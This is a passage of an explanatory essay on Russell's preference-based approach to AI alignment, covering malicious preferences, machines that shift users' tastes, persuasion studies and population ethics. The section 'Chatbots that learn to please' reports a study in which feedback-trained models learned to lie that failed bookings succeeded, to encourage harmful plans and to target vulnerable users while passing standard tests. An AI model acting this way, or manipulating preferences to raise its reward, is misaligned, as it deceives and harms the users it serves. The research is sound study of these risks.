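Segal and Zhou prove that if the two methods give the same ranking, the rule must be a sum of functions of the corrected utilities. Either way, Alice's safety depends on Carol's view. If Carol agrees with Bob, the total becomes −6 + 4 + 4 = 2, and the humiliation goes ahead. Voting therefore works well against a few sadists but badly against a prejudiced majority, the case Williams raised.

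Courts sometimes exclude the majority's prejudices. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because of her interracial remarriage. The court acknowledged that private biases might be beyond the law's reach, but held that "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect". Judges have to explain such rulings, and others can challenge them. A machine's designers could let a similar body decide which preferences to exclude, rather than decide themselves.

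Designers could also protect the victims without judging anyone's motives. Goodin distinguishes input filters, which keep certain preferences out of the calculation, from output filters such as rights, which forbid certain results whatever people want. He prefers input filters, partly because even counting a wish to degrade people disrespects them. But a machine often can't tell malice from fear, moral disapproval or weak caring, whereas it can usually tell when someone is about to suffer serious harm. A right not to suffer such harm would protect the outsider whatever the villagers' motives. Mild dislike could still decide smaller matters that the right wouldn't cover, such as who gets a job or where the town builds its garbage dump.

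## Preferences that change, and machines that change them

Real people's preferences shift, unlike those of the people in the examples so far, and Russell distinguishes two ways this happens. In a preference update, Harriet learns more about what she already wanted, as when she tastes durian for the first time. A preference change makes her want something different for reasons other than better evidence about her old preferences. His extreme examples are drugs and brain surgery, but advertising or new friends can have a similar effect more slowly.

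In theory, one can distinguish learning what one likes from having one's likes changed. Suppose Harriet thinks durian is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to her, so its expected value is 0. One bite will move her estimate to 10 or −10, but the average of those is still 0. Someone who is only learning can't expect her estimate to move in a particular direction, because she should already have adjusted it. If Harriet can predict that two weeks of durian advertisements will raise her estimate from 0 to 8, the advertisements are doing more than informing her. The test is hard to apply in practice, since people often misjudge what they will enjoy. Watching her buy durian every week won't settle the question either, because she would do that whether she had learned that she liked it or the advertisements had changed her taste.

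Russell rejects a rule that machines must leave people's existing preferences unchanged. He considers it impossible to follow, because preferences respond to experience and a useful household robot changes its owner's experience every day. It would also be strange to want preferences frozen. In the 2022 essay, Russell points out that newborns lack the rich preferences of adults. Children probably acquire many of these preferences through something like inverse reinforcement learning, adopting whatever wishes would explain the behavior of the people around them.

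### Which self to serve

Ulysses ordered his sailors to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore his pleas once he could hear the Sirens, whose song lured ships onto the rocks. The sailors obeyed the earlier Ulysses rather than the later one, and few readers think they were wrong. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, give a version with less at stake in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

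Ulysses is an easy case because the spell is brief and doing what he asks while bewitched would kill him. Russell also mentions a harder case from medicine. People's wishes about treatment and end-of-life care often change dramatically once they are seriously ill, even when their minds are clear. Suppose a healthy woman signs a form refusing a ventilator and two years later, ill but lucid, asks for one. She may have learned that life with the illness is better than she had imagined, in which case her later wish is better informed. Or fear may have changed what she wants. Most people would follow her current wish, and so would a machine that serves people's current preferences, but that machine would also untie Ulysses when he asked.

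Russell's other puzzle is why anyone would choose to want something else. If Harriet prefers A to B, an experience that makes her prefer B will lead her to choose B, which is worse by her present standards. One answer is that she may be unable to get A. If she can't afford the city apartment she wants, learning to love the suburbs leaves her no worse off by those standards and spares her years of longing. People change their preferences this way on purpose, often sensibly. The idea is less comfortable when a machine changes her preferences for her because suburban houses are easier to find.

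The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose book *Choosing for Changing Selves* Russell cites, answers both questions by treating a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a small society. He proposes that people rate each option by a weighted average of the utilities these selves assign to it. Choosing to change can then be rational, because the future self's satisfaction already counts.

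Suppose fast food tonight is worth −10 to the Alice who gave the original instruction, 4 to Alice this evening, and −6 to Alice next week. With equal weights, the average is −4 and the assistant should refuse. If this evening's Alice gets 80 percent of the weight and the others get 10 percent each, the average is 1.6 and the assistant should order. The answer depends on the weights, and the values for each self must also be on a common scale, as they must when comparing different people.

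A more serious objection for a machine is that the choice helps determine which future selves there will be. If the assistant can turn next week's Alice into someone who is delighted to have eaten fast food, with a utility of 20, the equally weighted average rises from −4 to almost 5. Averaging over selves may be good advice for a person who has to live as all of them, but as a machine's objective it rewards producing future selves who are easy to please.

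### Moral progress and moral decline

The preferences of whole societies change too. Russell says that no sensible person today would want to copy the preferences of second-century Rome, with its gladiators, slave economy and massacres of defeated peoples. He adds that later generations may be equally repelled by how people now treat animals. A machine built with a fixed Roman objective would still be staging gladiator fights today. The three principles avoid this by directing machines to serve the current preferences of whoever is alive at the time.

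That is an advantage over any list of values written down once. But the machines follow people in whatever direction they go. Russell writes that moral standards evolve as civilization "progresses—or drifts, if you prefer", and his principles give no way to tell the two apart. He remarks that many supporters of the Third Reich may not have started out as genocidal sadists. A machine following the preferences of Germans through the 1930s would have changed with them. It would have counted the victims' preferences as well, but enough hostile wishes can outweigh those, as the villagers' wishes outweighed the outsider's. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice would help only as long as the people applying it didn't change in the same way.

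Designers could try to prevent decline by building in the values of their own time. Russell discusses this in an endnote, where the people of 2019 want their machines to respect 2019 preferences instead of the supposedly shallow ones of 2099. He compares this to a constitution that forbids amendments. He thinks the people of 2099 should be able to override the old preferences if they decide to "after suitable deliberation", since they have to live with the consequences. The condition about deliberation seems right, but it adds to the three principles, which cover only what people prefer and not how they came to prefer it.

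Serving current preferences also gives people today a power over the future that Russell doesn't discuss there. Preferences, as he uses the term, rank whole futures. A man may care a great deal that his great-grandchildren keep the family religion, and while he is alive, his wish counts in full. A machine could serve it by influencing what schools teach. Parents and governments have always shaped the wishes of later generations, but with weaker tools.

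### Ten days of clips

A machine may also change people's preferences without anyone wanting it to. According to Russell, the reason is simple: it makes them easier to satisfy. Suppose a feed can show a user documentaries, worth 5 a day to her, or outrage clips, worth 2 a day. Three days of clips shift her tastes, and from then on a day of clips is worth 8. Over ten days, judging each day by her tastes on that day:

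- documentaries score 10 × 5 = 50
- clips score 3 × 2 + 7 × 8 = 62

A feed that maximizes this total will show her clips. By her original tastes, ten days of clips are worth only 10 × 2 = 20. The feed needs only enough data to learn that this sequence scores well, not malice or a theory of persuasion.

It also has to plan far enough ahead. Over six days, the two schedules tie at 30, so a feed that plans for five days will show documentaries, and one that plans for seven will show clips. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences, when a machine can cause a one-way switch from the first to the second. If the machine can earn a higher average reward after the switch than it ever could without switching the person's preferences, it will cause the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead.

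Shorter planning isn't a reliable solution. Clickbait gets more attention today but reduces users' trust in the site later, and a system that plans only for today doesn't account for that loss. This was one reason YouTube explored planning over longer periods. A longer horizon can create an incentive to influence people or remove one, depending on the case.

In both the book and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell's real-world example is the social media feed that makes its users more predictable. Later research offers better evidence that there is an incentive to change users than that feeds actually change them. Studies by Micah Carroll and others in 2022 and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans in 2023 found that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning can learn to shift the preferences of simulated users when that raises later engagement.

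The best-known field experiment gives less support to Russell's larger claims. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarization did not change significantly. The experiment measured political attitudes, not tastes in content, and three months without a ranked feed may not undo the effects of years with one. Still, the result makes it harder to blame click-maximizing for the resurgence of fascism, as Russell's book does. Some feeds also choose each item for its immediate appeal, and such a feed is not designed to give up clicks for three days to gain more over the following seven.

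An off switch offers little protection here. Neth notes that a machine's proposal might change what the person prefers, and that a machine that lets people switch it off still has an incentive to make their preferences easier to satisfy. The user in the example would have rejected the clips on the first day, but by the fourth she would object if somebody took them away.

### Eight ways to judge the result

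In an assistance game, the machine doesn't know θ, the person's preferences, but θ stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it move. In their model, θ is the person's state of mind, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and the machine's action a affects where it goes next:

- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
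- R_θ(s, a, s′) is what that step is worth as judged by someone in state θ

When a machine can change a person's preferences, the same step can have a different value under each set of preferences, and the mathematics doesn't determine which value counts. In one example, a machine can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he would hate. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores 100 by his new ones. If the machine adds up these scores over more than two steps, it gets the highest total by converting him. No plan is best by both standards, because the original Bob would never want to see such material, even if he became a believer, and the converted Bob would always want to see it.

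Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the standard. The table applies them to the ten days of clips, assuming that without the feed, the user would have found the documentaries herself and kept her tastes.

| Objective | Tastes that judge each day | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has on that day | Clips, 62 to 50 | Rewards changing her tastes |
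| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Clips, 80 to 50 | Rewards it even more, since her earlier tastes count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Documentaries, 50 to 20 | Holds her to tastes she might outgrow |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had that day without the machine | Documentaries | Can't value improvement beyond what would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has on that day, but the machine may not alter their course | Documentaries | May leave the machine almost nothing it can do |
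| Myopic | Today's, ignoring the future | Documentaries | Chooses clickbait, and plans badly |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every set she might come to have | Documentaries | Often permits only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already resemble some of these objectives, although nobody chose the methods for that reason. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. Training on human ratings often resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

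Initial reward seems safest because the machine has no incentive to change a person's preferences once it has learned them, but those initial preferences can be a bad standard. If a therapy chatbot learns a patient's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy habits of thought, it will keep encouraging those habits after he begins to question them. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because the chatbot may already have kept him from changing.

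A machine that serves initial preferences can push someone away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A machine that serves his original ambition will motivate him to write and then keep him writing for as long as it can, even though he is miserable. Natural shifts and privileged reward can fail in the same way.

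ParetoUD is one of their own proposals. A plan qualifies only if it is at least as good as having no machine, by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. Among the qualifying plans, the machine picks one that can't be improved by one standard without getting worse by another. In the example, a single day of clips lowers the score by her original tastes to 47, below the 50 she would have had without the feed, so only the documentaries qualify, which she would have watched anyway.

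The caution looks sensible for outrage clips. Now suppose the numbers stay the same, but the clips are piano lessons and the documentaries are computer games. The lessons are dull for three days and a pleasure afterwards. Most people would now want the machine to encourage the change, but initial reward and ParetoUD still forbid it, while real-time reward recommends it for the same reason that it recommended outrage. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a case may not settle which influence is legitimate, so someone has to judge what kind of change it is.

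Their model assumes that the machine knows every set of preferences the person could have and how each would arise, so better inference wouldn't remove the difficulty. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and children who are changing, and usually do so acceptably, without any theory of which self to serve.

### Chatbots that learn to please

Language models offer a more direct test of the incentive than feeds do, because researchers can control the training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every case, but within a few rounds it had learned harmful ways to earn approval.

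In one setting, the simulated users asked for help with bookings. The booking tool failed, and users who were told about the error gave poor ratings, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support for plans such as returning to drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. In a third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.

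Only the third setting resembles the feed that changes tastes. In the first, the model deceives, and in the second, it exploits a wish the user already has. But all three problems arise because the model's reward depends on a person's reaction, which the model can affect.

Most worryingly, when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to this treatment, the model learned to recognize them from cues about their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly missed the problem. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Discarding conversations that another model judged harmful worked better, but in the booking setting it also taught the model the subtler tactic of talking users out of traveling instead of lying about bookings.

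The users in these experiments were language models, and Williams and colleagues call the setting with the undecided users unrealistic. But they argue that the result requires only that a small minority of real people reward bad advice, which seems a safe assumption. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce these strategies, but not how strongly real people would respond to them.

### What conversations do to people

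Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested whether machines can change people's preferences. Most of them measure opinions, which mix beliefs about the facts with preferences about what should happen. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people rated their agreement with statements about British politics before and after talking to a model that argued for one side. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 percentage points further than a fixed AI-written message, making it 41 percent more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 percent. These figures imply a total shift of about 10 points per conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

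Some of that shift may be ordinary learning. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) comes closer to isolating a change in preferences by holding the facts constant. Its 336 participants discussed US defense spending with chatbots that all gave the same accurate information, framed in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. One conversation shifted how people wanted the government to spend. They moved toward the chatbot's position when its values matched theirs, and away from it when they clashed. That limits how well a machine can persuade people whose values it doesn't know, but a machine that knows its user's values can choose a framing that matches them.

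In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the wrongness of acts, such as a manager promoting an underqualified relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after arguments for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after arguments for leniency. Two weeks later, the averages had moved further in the same directions, to 4.7 and 6.8. Ratings barely changed for acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot.

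The study is small, and the figures for strictness come from only 26 people. The chatbots always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme ratings tend to drift when people repeat a test. The neutral cases averaged about 5.5, so such a drift wouldn't show up in them, although Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule it out. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish wrongdoers was weaker and less consistent, so the chatbots may have changed what people thought about the acts more than what they wanted done about them.

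*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured values directly, using a standard questionnaire about what matters to people in life. In each of three rounds, 200 adults read a dilemma, wrote advice for the person facing it, and filled in the questionnaire. In the second round, some of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest read a fixed AI-written reply. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities toward a more personal focus, even though the researchers had presented the chatbot as a thinking partner. Value priorities are closer than political opinions to what Russell means by preferences, but a temporary shift on a questionnaire is a much smaller change than a new ranking of whole lives.

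The clearest evidence about preferences concerns whom people want to confide in. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned each person to talk with one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, including those who had asked for a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

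Even this might reflect learning rather than a change in preferences. Before the conversations, people expected less emotional support from AI than from humans, and some may have found it better than they expected. If so, they learned something true about AI and acted on it. They might still end up with fewer people to talk to, which they might have rejected at the start. The distinction between learning and changing preferences doesn't settle whether that is a harm.

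In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one. Across the experiments, the effects on attitudes and behavior were uncorrelated. People who said they had learned more changed their attitudes more, but they weren't more likely to act. The participants were paid survey-takers, and signing a petition is easy. Still, if a machine can change what people do without a matching change in what they think, it can also corrupt the evidence it is supposed to use, under the third principle, to learn their preferences.

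### Preferences about change itself

Since machines can't avoid changing people's preferences, Russell suggests that they learn which kinds of change people would accept. He calls these preferences about change meta-preferences. They have to concern the process of change rather than the result, because wanting to have a particular preference often amounts to having it already. If Harriet says she would like to want less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference.

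Russell's examples of acceptable processes for changing preferences are traveling the world, joining a lively intellectual community, and spending time alone to think about life. He calls such processes preference-neutral, meaning that people don't expect them to push their preferences in any particular direction. He compares them to running an experiment, where people don't know the result in advance but expect to be better off for having it. Neutrality isn't enough, since a blow to the head might also be neutral, and nobody expects it to improve their preferences.

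Russell contrasts this with "nudges", in which an employer or government arranges choices so that people save more or eat better. A nudge depends on somebody's idea of a better life. Russell prefers aids that show people the long-term consequences of a decision while they are making it. In the ten-day example, such an aid would show the user on the first day what three days of clips tend to do to people's tastes, and let her decide.

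Whether a process is neutral depends on who is predicting the outcome. Suppose Harriet is choosing among three long trips and cannot predict how any of them would change her. A machine with records of a million travelers may be able to predict that one of the trips would leave four out of five people like her content with a cheaper, simpler life. All three trips are neutral to Harriet, but the machine can choose how her preferences are likely to change by recommending one. Requiring the trip to be neutral according to the machine's predictions would prevent this, but few processes would qualify if the machine predicts people well. The machine could instead tell Harriet what it predicts and leave the choice to her. That seems the best of these options, but the trip would no longer be neutral even to Harriet, and the change would be acceptable because she had given informed consent.

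Russell acknowledges that people also disagree about which processes are neutral. A teacher may see a university seminar as open inquiry, while a student's devout parents see it as slow corruption. The parents may be right that it tends to make students less religious.

Machines can also influence meta-preferences. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he approves of the process that converted him, so a machine that consults him afterwards will find no objection. A machine could also change his attitude to persuasion first and introduce the theories later. The study of emotional support found a mild version of this effect. Talking to an AI made people more willing to talk to one again, and so to let it influence them further. People also have trouble objecting to a process they don't notice. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing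 than the neutral one.

Designers could hold a machine to the meta-preferences that people had before it arrived. This prevents the trick but has the same weakness as initial reward, since someone raised to distrust all outside influence could never use the machine to broaden their outlook. Designers could also require a person's approval both before and after a change. That would rule out the outrage clips, which the user would have refused at the start, and the life of the unhappy poet, who regrets it at the end. It would permit piano lessons for someone who wants to learn. But it works only if the machine hasn't influenced the first approval, and few people will meet a capable machine for the first time as adults.

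Carroll and colleagues' model can't yet represent these wishes directly, because its reward functions evaluate actions, not changes from one reward function to another. The researchers suggest adding evaluations of those changes, but the machine would then have to learn these too from people whose preferences it is already changing.

Russell thinks people will almost certainly want to use education and social reform to make one another more altruistic and less sadistic, proud and envious, and he asks whether machines should help. He notes the risks of doing this on a global scale and recommends "extreme caution". His equations show one of those risks. Suppose a poor man with an intrinsic well-being of 2 lives next to a rich man with 20, and neither cares about the other. Their utilities add up to 22. If a machine makes the poor man give his neighbor's well-being a weight of 0.5, his utility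 rises from 2 to 12 and the total rises to 32. The machine could raise the total by the same amount by improving the poor man's own well-being by 10, but that would probably cost more.

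## Future people, animals and others who cannot show their preferences

A machine can observe living people and ask them what they want, even if it changes their preferences, but it can't do either with people who will be born in 2200. Animals make many choices that a machine could observe, but Russell's first principle counts only human preferences. The principle also assumes that the machine wants nothing for itself.

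### Two ways to count future people

Russell worries about the possibly vast number of people not yet born, but he also says that his machines will carry out "the current preferences of current humans". On an indirect reading of the first principle, future people count only through what living people want for them. On a direct reading, the principle covers everyone who will ever live, so the machine must also predict what future people will want and take it into account.

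The direct reading is barely compatible with the third principle. Russell ties preferences to choices that people make or might make, and people born in 2200 will make choices. Some of those choices are easy to predict. Human biology changes slowly, so these people will presumably want to avoid pain, hunger and thirst, whatever their religious views or taste in music.

Suppose a cheap way of burying nuclear waste is worth 1 unit of utility to each of the 8 billion people alive now, but in 200 years the containers will leak and 10 billion people will each lose 3 units. If the machine counts future people's preferences directly, the loss of 30 billion units outweighs the gain of 8 billion, and it should advise against cheap burial. If it counts only living people's preferences, the answer depends on how much they mind the leak. If they mind it as much as losing half a unit each, on average,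 cheap burial still has a net gain of 4 billion units, and the machine recommends it. It would do the same if each future person lost 300 units, unless living people minded the larger loss more.

The discount factor in an assistance game can produce the same advice under the direct reading. It hardly matters for an afternoon of housework, but here it decides the outcome. At 1 percent a year, a loss 200 years away counts for about 13 percent of its size, so the 30 billion shrinks to 4 billion and cheap burial becomes the better choice.

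Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suspects that assistance games may already commit designers to something like the indirect reading, because they pool the preferences of existing people. He warns that this could lead to a "dictatorship of the present", in which no loss to later generations, however large, would change a decision.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* argues that we have obligations to people who have not been born, using an example like this one. Suppose you leave a hazard lying around, and ten years later it injures a child. It would be odd if you were to blame only when the child had already been born at the time you left it there.

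The direct reading could give future people far more weight than the living, though, because there may be so many of them. If 8 billion people live at any one time, each for 80 years, another 500 million years would bring about 50 quadrillion people, or six million for each person alive today. A machine that counted them all equally would impose almost any sacrifice on the living for a tiny but lasting improvement. Few living people would build or buy it, for the same reason that nobody would buy a household robot like Robbie if it left for Somalia to help people in greater need instead of making its owner's dinner. The indirect reading avoids this and fits Russell's wording better, but it leaves future people entirely dependent on the goodwill of the living.

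### People who would not otherwise exist

The waste example assumed that the same 10 billion people will be alive in 200 years either way. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that this is almost never true. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After 200 years, there may be hardly anyone alive who would have existed under the other policy.

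So cheap burial leads to one group of 10 billion people with a welfare of, say, 97 each, and safe burial leads to a different group with 100 each. (Welfare here means how well a life goes, with zero for a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.) The leak makes nobody in the first group worse off, because with safe burial they would never have lived. Under Russell's test, each of them could watch a film of their own life but would have no other film to compare it with. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

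A machine that only predicts future people's preferences and tries not to frustrate them will therefore have no reason to reject cheap burial. To reject it, the machine has to judge one population better than another with different members. The indirect reading handles this case better, because living people who care about the distant future usually want whoever is alive then to have good lives.

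Comparing two populations is fairly easy when they are the same size, but hard when a policy also affects how many people there are. Russell expects machines to face such choices, for instance when governments ask them for climate policies that might limit population growth, and he cites China's one-child policy as a decision of this kind that people have already made. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help because it adds up utilities over a fixed list of people. *Population Ethics* explains that utilitarians agree on maximizing the sum of well-being in a fixed population but disagree about what to do when the population can change.

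### Totals, averages and the zero point

Suppose 10 billion people each have a welfare of 100, for a total of 1,000 billion. If the population doubles and everyone's welfare falls to 51 percent of what it was, there are 20 billion people at 51, and the total rises by 2 percent to 1,020 billion. After six such doublings, there are 640 billion people at about 1.8, and the total is about 1,126 billion. A machine that maximizes total welfare would choose this crowded world, where life is barely worth living, over the original one.

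Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion. Russell describes it with smaller drops in welfare, so each step looks more harmless and the final population is far larger. He reports that Parfit looked for a solution for over thirty years without success.

The calculation also requires the machine to know exactly where a life stops being worth living, which preferences may not reveal. Subtracting 2 from everyone's welfare does not affect choices about a fixed population, because every option's total falls by the same amount, but it can reverse the answer when populations differ in size. The original 10 billion people would then have a total of 980 billion, and the 640 billion people a total of about −154 billion. A person's choices between possible lives do not show where a life stops being worth living, since none of those choices is between living and never having existed.

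Maximizing average welfare avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because an average of 100 is better than one of 1.8. But it also implies that adding people who suffer terribly can be better than adding a much larger number of very happy people. If the same 10 billion people start at 100, adding another 10 billion at 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding 100 million at −100 lowers it only to about 98. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and Eckersley lists it among the consequences that a satisfactory ranking should avoid.

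### Why no ranking satisfies everyone

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that this difficulty is not peculiar to totals and averages. Eckersley presents a simple one, which starts from four conditions that most people find reasonable:

- Quality: some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members have lives barely worth living.
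- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: if a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to share a level slightly above that of the badly off.
- Egalitarian dominance: of two populations of the same size, one with perfect equality is better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.

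No ranking of populations can satisfy all four. The following numbers illustrate why:

| Population | Compared with the row above | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion at 100 | – | – |
| 10 billion at 101 and 990 billion at 1 | No worse | Dominance addition |
| 1,000 billion at 2 | No worse | Inequality aversion |
| 1,000 billion at 3 | Better | Egalitarian dominance |

The last population is therefore better than the first. But the quality condition makes the first at least as good as the last, so the ranking is circular. If 100 seems too low for a very happy life, or 990 billion people too few, larger numbers give the same result. Ranking populations by total welfare avoids this circle because it violates the quality condition. Ranking them by average welfare violates dominance addition instead, since the average falls from 100 to 2 in the first step.

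Eckersley argues that a machine can't avoid the problem by learning from people instead of starting from axioms, because people's choices contain the same conflict. Someone asked about each row may well agree with every step and then reject the result. If the machine has to turn these answers into a single utility function, it must override at least one of them. This is also a problem for the indirect reading, because living people's preferences about the future may contain the same circle.

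Russell suspects that the theory is "missing some fundamental axioms" like those for individual choice. Adding axioms can't make an inconsistent set consistent, so this kind of solution would have to replace one of the four conditions with something people can accept. He argues more convincingly that people should solve the problem before machines make such choices. Otherwise, he warns, people may regret machines that steer toward a huge population that is barely contented or a tiny one that is very happy.

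### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Some philosophers think the search for a perfect ranking has given the Repugnant Conclusion too much importance. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues argued in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (2021) that a theory can be adequate even if it implies this conclusion. The 29 signatories include Toby Ord, who commented on a draft of Russell's book. Not all of them accept the conclusion. Michael Huemer does, and he argued in 2008 that our intuitions about it are unreliable because nobody can really picture such large numbers. A life at 1.8 is also, by definition, worth living, though the phrase "barely worth living" tends to suggest misery.

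That is a reasonable defense of the 640 billion people, but it is harder to extend to another implication of the total view. One billion people in agony at −100 and 1,200 billion people at 1 total 1,100 billion, so the total view ranks this world above one with 10 billion people at 100. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), Arrhenius replaces the requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker one and still proves that no ranking meets all his conditions. A machine that maximized the total would fail the weaker requirement too.

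Other philosophers dispute the theorems. Hyde's *Rejection of the Impossibility Theorem for Theory X* argues against a version that Arrhenius published in 2000. Knutsson rejects the idea that one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering, and cites Arrhenius's theorems as an example of work that relies on it. The circle in the table includes nobody with a bad life, so Knutsson's objection alone doesn't resolve it.

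### When the machine is unsure which theory is right

Russell doubts that it makes sense for a machine to give each moral theory a probability and choose whatever has the highest expected moral value. This would be an obvious extension of his own proposal, which centers on uncertainty about preferences. But it is not clear what it means to give a moral theory a probability, as one would for tomorrow's weather, and the theories can differ so much that the average is no guide.

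Suppose a machine is 99 percent confident in the average view and 1 percent confident in the total view. Its designers scale both so that 10 billion people at 100 score 100. A future with 50 trillion people at 2 then scores 2 on the average view and 10,000 on the total view. Its expected score is

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 10,000 ≈ 102

so the machine prefers it, although it is almost sure that the view recommending it is wrong. Eckersley notes that any fixed exchange rate between totals and averages can break down like this when technology allows a much larger population. He adds that a "parliament", in which moral theories vote or bargain, has a version of the same problem.

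Defenders of moral uncertainty, including Ord, MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, can answer that ignoring the uncertainty means acting as if one theory were certainly true. Waiting for philosophers to agree is also a choice, since governments make decisions about population and climate every year. Russell in particular should find this persuasive, because he objects to machines that are certain of their objectives. But while Robbie becomes less uncertain about Harriet's wishes by watching her, he cannot learn from this whether the total view is correct.

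Eckersley proposes letting a machine leave some comparisons open. It could give each comparison a probability and ask people when the best option doesn't lead by a large enough margin. He proves that some conflict would remain. If a circle has n steps, at least one of its conditions has at least a 1/n chance of being violated. The table's circle has four steps, including the one back to the start, so a machine cannot be more than 75 percent sure of every step. He recommends such uncertainty for high-stakes systems and conjectures that it would also make powerful machines less likely to disempower people.

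If people are as undecided as the machine, asking them will not tell it the right answer. But asking keeps the decision with people, which is a good reason for the machine to ask before doing something that can't be undone.

For some decisions, the theories may not need to agree on everything. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* considers whether they might all recommend the same policy, given the actual facts of climate change. If so, a machine could give useful advice on Russell's own example without settling the dispute. Human extinction is a harder case. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that even someone confident that survival is good may need to know how good it is before deciding how much to spend on it. On the total view, extinction could mean losing 50 quadrillion lives' worth of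 welfare, while on the average view it might make little difference.

### Animals

Unlike future people, animals can show what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning began with an insect, and researchers measure how much a hen wants a nest by how heavy a door she will push to reach it. The mathematics of assistance games doesn't require a human. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell said that a machine's partner could be "any entity that wants a machine to do something good for it". Animals are left out because the first principle covers only human preferences.

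On Russell's account, a machine should give animals weight only because people care about them or benefit from having them around. If it gave them any more weight, it would value them more than people do, which he calls "a difficult position to sustain". He blames much of the harm people do to animals and the environment on short-sightedness, which a machine that plans ahead could help correct. If people come to care more about animals, the machines will give animals more weight.

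Russell adds in an endnote that giving every living animal equal weight would be catastrophic, because there are about fifty thousand Antarctic krill for each person.

Critics call a preference for one's own species speciesism. *Science and Speciesism* recounts that Richard Ryder introduced the term in the early 1970s and that Peter Singer took it up in *Animal Liberation* (1975), appealing to Bentham's rule that each is to count for one and none for more than one. Singer's principle gives equal weight to equal interests, so a krill would count for less than a person if its interests were weaker. If they were a billionth as strong, fifty thousand krill would together count for 0.00005 of a person. Russell's krill example therefore does not rebut the charge of speciesism, although nobody knows how strong a krill's interests are, and a large enough error in estimating them could be as catastrophic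 as he fears.

His main argument is harder to defend when most people don't care. Suppose a town of 100 people keeps 1,000 hens in cramped cages. Cheaper eggs benefit each person by 1 unit, and the cages harm each hen by 2 units. Ninety people are indifferent to the hens, and the other ten each mind the cages as much as losing 5 units. The machine counts a gain of 100 against a loss of 50, so it keeps the cages. If it also counted the hens directly, giving harm to a hen a tenth of the weight of harm to a person, their loss would add 200 and the machine would remove the cages.

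Russell can reply that some of the ninety are indifferent because they have never seen the inside of the shed. His films of whole lives could show it to them. If twenty more people came to care as much as the first ten, the loss would be 150 and the machine would remove the cages. This reply addresses indifference that comes from ignorance, but not the indifference of people who know about the cages and still don't care.

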